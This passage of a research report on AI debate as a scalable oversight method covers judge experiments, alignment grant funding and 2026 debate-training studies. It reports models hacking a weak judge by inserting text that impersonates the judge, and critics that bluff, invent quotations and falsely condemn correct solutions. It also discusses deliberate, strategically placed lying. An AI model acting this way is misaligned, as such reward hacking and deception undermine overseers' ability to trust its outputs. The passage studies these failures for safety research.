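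*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also provides some evidence on how far debate corrects mistaken judges. The experiments involved 507 people and ten scientific and technological topics that few of them knew well. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about their topic. Judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy, in which a single model argues for its answer, did not improve accuracy. When groups of judges voted, with some votes counting more than others, accuracy reached 65.3%. However, random guessing would score 50%, and the debaters had not been trained to exploit judges.

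The claim about deployment is hard to defend because users will ask questions unlike those in training. The team suggested continuing to train the model during deployment to correct new kinds of dishonesty as they appear. This needs a reward signal that still works on the new questions. It also corrects dishonesty only after it occurs, so it offers little protection where a single dishonest answer could cause a disaster.

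The remaining claim is that mostly correct answers are enough. Learning theory usually guarantees a success rate of 1 − ε, where ε is a small error rate. If ε is one in a thousand and the errors fall at random, few will land on questions that matter much. But a sufficiently capable model could choose where they fall, answering 999 routine questions correctly and lying about the one that matters. The team's simplest suggestion was to average over many outputs so that no single response decides anything, but this would not help if the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

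Correct answers can also do harm. Many programs may solve the same task, and a model could pick one that leaves an opening for a later attack. The team wanted an "unexploitable search" method that would force the model to choose among valid solutions in a suitably random way. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that debaters who are honest and follow the rules can still do harm by disclosing information through the transcript that they should not.

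### Paying specialists to fill the gaps

According to the agenda, ten times as many theorists could work on alignment and still have enough to do with the problems already listed. Most of these problems don't depend on one another, so many people can work on them at once. The Institute needed a way to reach and pay researchers who had never worked on alignment.

The AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a grant fund of over £15 million, on 30 July 2025. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the partners as the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the Canadian research institute CIFAR, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund and two British public funders, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Researchers could apply for grants of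 up to £1 million. Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and private investors were to back companies with commercial alignment products.

OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and several philanthropic funders joined the Alignment Project in February 2026. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports £12 million in new money and a total of over £27 million, of which £5.6 million came from OpenAI. The Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. Resolution's founders, who include former members of the team, later called it the "£30m Alignment Project", apparently rounding up the official figure.

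The Alignment Project's call for proposals listed research questions for each discipline, and many of those on alignment concerned scalable oversight and debate. The organisers said this reflected what their own teams and collaborators had worked on and was not a ranking. They also welcomed projects on unlisted problems.

The awards look much broader. The Institute's announcement gives no sums for debate, interpretability, learning theory or any other area, so it doesn't show what share of the money went to each. It describes the 60 projects as spanning mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields. None of the three projects it picks out is about debate as such, but all three bear on gaps in the safety case:

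- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The division of labour resembles that between prover and estimator. LawZero also trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk that it deceives people or pursues goals of its own.
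- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris study mechanism design, the theory of setting rules so that self-interested participants behave as the designer intends. Debate is a set of rules of this kind. Bergemann and colleagues have since written *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026), on how to get honesty and obedience from agents whose preferences and abilities are unknown.
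- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training algorithm whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. If it works at scale, developers could better predict which solution training will reach, which is the missing step between a good equilibrium and a well-trained model.

### If debate fails

One reader of the agenda did not expect debate to work but was glad that the team had found subproblems that would be useful anyway. The reader pointed out that one could also start by asking how to make other methods work, such as learning from human feedback or model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system plans using a learned model of its surroundings. The team agreed that some of the resulting ideas should be independent of debate.

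Any method that relies on training has to deal with models that behave differently after release, or that fail only when the stakes are high. A sharper theorem about prover-estimator debate would lose most of its value if developers never used the protocol. So a fund that supports work in many fields can still get useful results even if the sceptics are right about debate.

Funding another scalable oversight method instead of debate would offer limited protection against obfuscated arguments. Irving told 80,000 Hours that obfuscation would probably also affect amplification and constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model judge answers against written principles, once developers use them on tasks that people can't reliably supervise. If all the funded methods shared this weakness, they could fail at the same time.

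### The founding of Resolution

Irving left the Institute in 2026 to start a nonprofit called Resolution, originally named Sequent. He told 80,000 Hours that he left because moving back to the United States was better for his partner. Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts from the alignment team joined him as founders, and more of their colleagues followed. The other founders came from Timaeus, a research group that applies singular learning theory to alignment. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) dates the nonprofit's founding to June and the announcement of its first large grant to July.

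The grant came from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is outright and another $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing the organisation needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* calls it the funder's largest AI safety grant ever. It is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project's £27 million fund, at the exchange rate used in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, which converts the £15 million launch sum to $20 million.

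The Institute has not repeated its programme. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, which announced the awards in February, promised a second round that summer, and UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* gave the same date. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though the Institute expects to run other academic grant programmes. The Institute still offers grant holders support from its alignment team. Neither Resolution's launch announcement nor Irving's interview names the person who now leads that team.

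Debate is one of several approaches Resolution is pursuing. Its initial areas are scalable oversight, complexity theory, learning theory, agent foundations (the mathematical study of idealised agents), philosophy and personas (clusters of related traits that models pick up from human writing). In its launch announcement, Resolution wrote that it knew of no approach that was highly likely to succeed alone, and that partial success in one area might fill a gap in another. It gave the example of debate, which is useless if the equilibrium is safe but practical training can't reach it, and so needs results from learning theory.

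Irving's remark that obfuscated arguments still have no good solution fits both this strategy and what his team wrote in 2025. He added that he had fully understood the problem only a couple of years earlier. His best guess now is that some combination of scalable oversight, personas and an understanding of how models learn will work.

He gave 80,000 Hours several reasons for not putting everything into one research area, even at a late stage. Spending more on computing for a single area tends to bring diminishing returns. Waiting for a clear signal to concentrate won't work, because he expects experts to still be arguing about timelines a week before somebody trains a superintelligent model. Researchers would also work badly if they feared losing their resources overnight. He counts a proof that some method must fail as a success, since it gives developers a reason to change course or slow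 down.

Much of this portfolio is theory, which Irving thinks AI companies neglect because experiments have worked well for them. He doubts that experiments with current models can settle how debate will work beyond human level. People can argue for hours and trade dozens of points, but he said the models of mid-2026 lose accuracy after a few turns.

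## What experiments with AI debaters have shown

In most early experiments, AI debaters argued over a reading-comprehension question about a long text that only they could read, and the judge saw only short quotations from it. Debate often helped the judge in that setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that without hidden text, debate did not significantly outperform asking the weak judge model the question directly. Few of these experiments trained the debaters. Those that did assigned each side an answer to defend, so they could not show whether debate teaches a model to give better answers. In 2026, two groups trained debaters that chose their own answers.

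### Training with a weak judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model's verdicts set the rewards. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. In the baseline, a solver wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, a critic attacked the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times on each debate. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the rest. The same model played solver and critic, and the researchers used the reference answers only to measure accuracy.

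Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone and 74.7% with debate, while training directly on the reference answers reached 77.3%. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between using the judge alone and training on the reference answers. The judge model solved 66.7% of the problems when it tried them itself.

Two percentage points is a small gain, but the runs differed more after the peak. With the judge alone, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, whereas with debate accuracy stayed close to its peak. This matters because, on a task without reference answers, developers could not tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop. Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of each training batch went to the solver.

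Kenton and colleagues also instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Early in training it complied, and sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later it stopped following the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as it had without it. They call this a mild test because a model that had learned to deceive might be much harder to correct than one following a prompt.

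A smaller experiment from July 2026 had a broadly similar result. Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B models on the harder problems in MATH, a widely used set of competition questions, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. Debate led to higher accuracy than consultancy but lower accuracy than training on the true answers. When a Qwen3-30B model judged instead, the methods performed about equally well, probably because that judge could already tell right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly.

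This is weak evidence by itself, because the results come from one random seed and Wells and colleagues put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for consultancy. Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model had nearly mastered the problems before training began. They suspect this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (words or parts of words), which left it room to improve.

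### Critics that bluff

In the DeepMind runs without a critic, the solver began to hack the judge by inserting text that impersonated the judge or a critic and declared the solution correct. It did this in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver did not learn to insert such text, and the judge's verdicts remained about as closely correlated with the truth as at the start.

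However, this worked only because Kenton and colleagues restricted the critic. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The main experiments penalised critiques that exceeded a limit of 50 to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, debate training leads to judge hacking unless something restrains the players.

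Even the restrained critic was not very honest. It found real gaps in solutions, but it also quibbled over matters such as whether a problem referred to real or complex numbers. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but the reward overrode this instruction, and late in training the critic rarely conceded. When the team weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem.

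Wells and colleagues saw similar behaviour. Their critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, even correct ones. In the longer version of the debate, the critic agreed with the solution at first, then called it incorrect in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, but the solver's answers kept improving.

This can happen because training compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. It rejects most correct solutions, but a correct attempt still receives a higher reward on average than a wrong one, so training favours correct answers. The method fails if the critic becomes equally persuasive against correct and wrong solutions.

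Brown-Cohen and Kenton are willing to accept a critic that lies. Users would see only the solver's first response, so the critic's job is to attack that response as hard as it can, whether or not it is correct. The two researchers are less comfortable with the hacking, because a word limit that stops bluster may also stop the critic from explaining a subtle flaw. Another concern is that the same model plays both roles, so training also rewards it for bluffing. Kenton and colleagues leave the effect of debate training on deception to future work.

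People are also vulnerable to bad arguments. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes debates in which one side's argument contained a cognitive bias. Human judges sided with that debater in 121 of 196 cases, or 62%. Only 13 of 194 written explanations alluded to the bias, and the judges who wrote them chose the biased debater about as often as the rest. Judges who based their decision on inconsistencies chose the biased debater in only two of eight cases, but eight cases are too few to support a firm conclusion.

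The effect of debate varies widely among AI judges. Carro and colleagues gave several models the same kind of debates they had shown to people. Accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2, but fell from 72.3% to 47.5% for the small model Gemma 3 4B. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not statistically significant. None of the debaters had been trained to win, so the results don't show how well these judges would withstand a practised opponent.

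### More rounds and stronger critics

If a critic can win by bluffing, letting the solver reply should help. The research group Arcadia Alignment tested this in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), using best-of-N sampling instead of training. In this method, a model produces N answers and the experimenter keeps the one the judge scores highest. This imitates some of the optimization pressure of training with much less compute.

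The debaters were Claude Sonnet 4.6 models, and the main judge was the weaker Qwen3.6-35B. The 28 questions covered programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs in the language Lean. For each question, the team generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Each question therefore required more than 52,000 responses and cost about $500.

On the programming questions, picking the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Rebuttals also helped on the visual puzzles but made results worse on the Lean proofs, where letting the solver think longer worked better than debate.

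Choosing the most effective critiques made no measurable difference. A critic that was only prompted did about as well as one that had been through the same selection as the solver. This is a problem for debate, which trains two opponents so that each will force the other to improve. Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from preliminary runs, in which critics that did not train alongside the solver produced results similar to or worse than having no critic.

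The two results may be compatible. Best-of-N sampling can select only from behaviour that a model already shows fairly often, while a long training run can develop tricks that the model almost never used at first. A fixed critic may therefore cope with the best of ten solutions but fail against a solver that has trained against it for thousands of steps. Arcadia Alignment calls its result inconclusive because sampling noise could have hidden a small benefit.

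Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found no benefit from rebuttals. They ran debates between existing models on code, logic and mathematics, and measured how well the judge identified right and wrong solutions. Their score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to both kinds of solution and is 1 for a perfect judge. The table lists the debaters' model first and the judge's second.

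| Task and models | Debate with rebuttals | Debate without rebuttals | Consultancy, full | Consultancy, solution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Logic, Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Maths, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |
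| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.729 |

Debate clearly beat both forms of consultancy for the stronger pairs, but the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. It also depended on the critic being better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges seem to have relied on the critic's claims more than they checked them. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of relevant cases it caught) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong.

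The critic in this experiment was free to agree with the solution, and its reasoning was visible. Julian Michael, who has worked on earlier debate experiments, objected that this was a grader with extra scaffolding and not an adversarial debate. He also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate. Elasky and colleagues replied with other measures, on which debate still helped the stronger pairs. For example, plain accuracy rose by 10.8 percentage points for the Gemini pair. The objection about the missing adversary still stands, and it makes the null result on rebuttals less informative, because rebuttals have little to correct when the critic has no reason to mislead.

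In the DeepMind experiments, giving the solver an extra turn to rebut the critic did not help the normal judge, but it raised the weakened judge's accuracy almost to that of a normal judge with no rebuttal. Rebuttals therefore seem most useful when the judge can't assess the critic's claims on its own.

### A trial of prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou tested the protocol designed to contain obfuscated arguments, which none of the experiments above used. They used small Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, on reading-comprehension questions about passages several thousand words long. The prover had to defend a claim such as "this is the correct answer". Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge.

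Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% without improving. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it had access to the passage.

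The trial did not meet the theorem's conditions. The prover often could not produce a coherent breakdown, let alone a stable one, and the estimator never became well calibrated. The judge's verdicts were noisy, so rewards were only weakly related to correctness. Guan and Hou updated the estimator five times for each prover update, in line with Brown-Cohen and colleagues' recommendation, but that could not make up for these problems.

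Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way language models learn, not merely to scale, but their evidence does not establish this. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model for only 120 iterations, which took four days, and they list model size among the limitations. They also trained the estimator directly on the judge's labels for subclaims, which is more help than it would get from the bets in the protocol. Its failure to learn even from those labels suggests weak models or noisy labels more than bad incentives. The trial shows that the protocol is hard to get working, but it provides little evidence about how the protocol would perform with capable models.

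### No direct test of obfuscated arguments

No published experiment appears to have tested whether trained AI debaters produce obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou kept their debates shallow and did not measure obfuscation. They cite *OPTAGENT* (Bi, Lu and colleagues, 2025) when they describe how a prover could hide a flaw behind a problem such as primality testing, but the models in that paper work together on a problem, exchange reasoning and then vote on the answer, so hiding a flaw would not help any of them.

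The mathematics experiments could easily miss the obfuscated arguments problem. A solution to a competition question is short enough for the critic to check every step, which makes these debates more like doubly-efficient debate than recursive debate. If the critic can't find the faulty step, it can solve the question another way and show that it gets a different answer. An obfuscated argument is dangerous when the full case is too large to write out and nobody can work out the answer independently. The DeepMind debates also had at most three turns, while reaching one of 1,024 final steps by repeated halving takes ten rounds.

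Irving told 80,000 Hours that accuracy drops after a few turns, so longer debates may not be informative yet. If nobody finds obfuscated arguments in current debates, that may be because the models are too weak to build them.

One result from DeepMind is closer to the obfuscated arguments problem. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic using the reference answers as a training signal. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Similarly, the honest debater in the 2020 experiments knew that an argument was wrong but could not show the judge why. The cause may be different here, because Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was hard to persuade or the feedback was noisy. They do not report whether the critic could locate the flaws.

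### How reliable is reliable enough?

Irving and Barnes discussed the design of such experiments in 2025, in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement of prover-estimator debate. Irving thought that experiments since the original debate paper had been "too underpowered in various ways" to detect obfuscated arguments, and that as a result too little empirical work had examined the problem in detail. He hoped for more experiments with people and for datasets designed to elicit obfuscated arguments.

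Barnes wanted better-informed, well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each debate. She also wanted a high standard of success, with the judge getting the correct answer "with very high reliability". Most studies test whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. She pointed out that showing this requires many examples, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. Irving agreed, and said he had recently told Pfau that this high standard set Barnes's experiments apart from some of the later ones.

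In 2020, Barnes's team aimed for more than 90% of all verdicts to be correct. The largest recent experiment with human judges, by Carro and colleagues, fell well short of that. Each side had three turns of at most 100 words, and the judges' accuracy was only 57.6%. Among verdicts given with at least 85% confidence after the debate, 75% were correct, a figure that also includes judges who went on to discuss the debate in groups.
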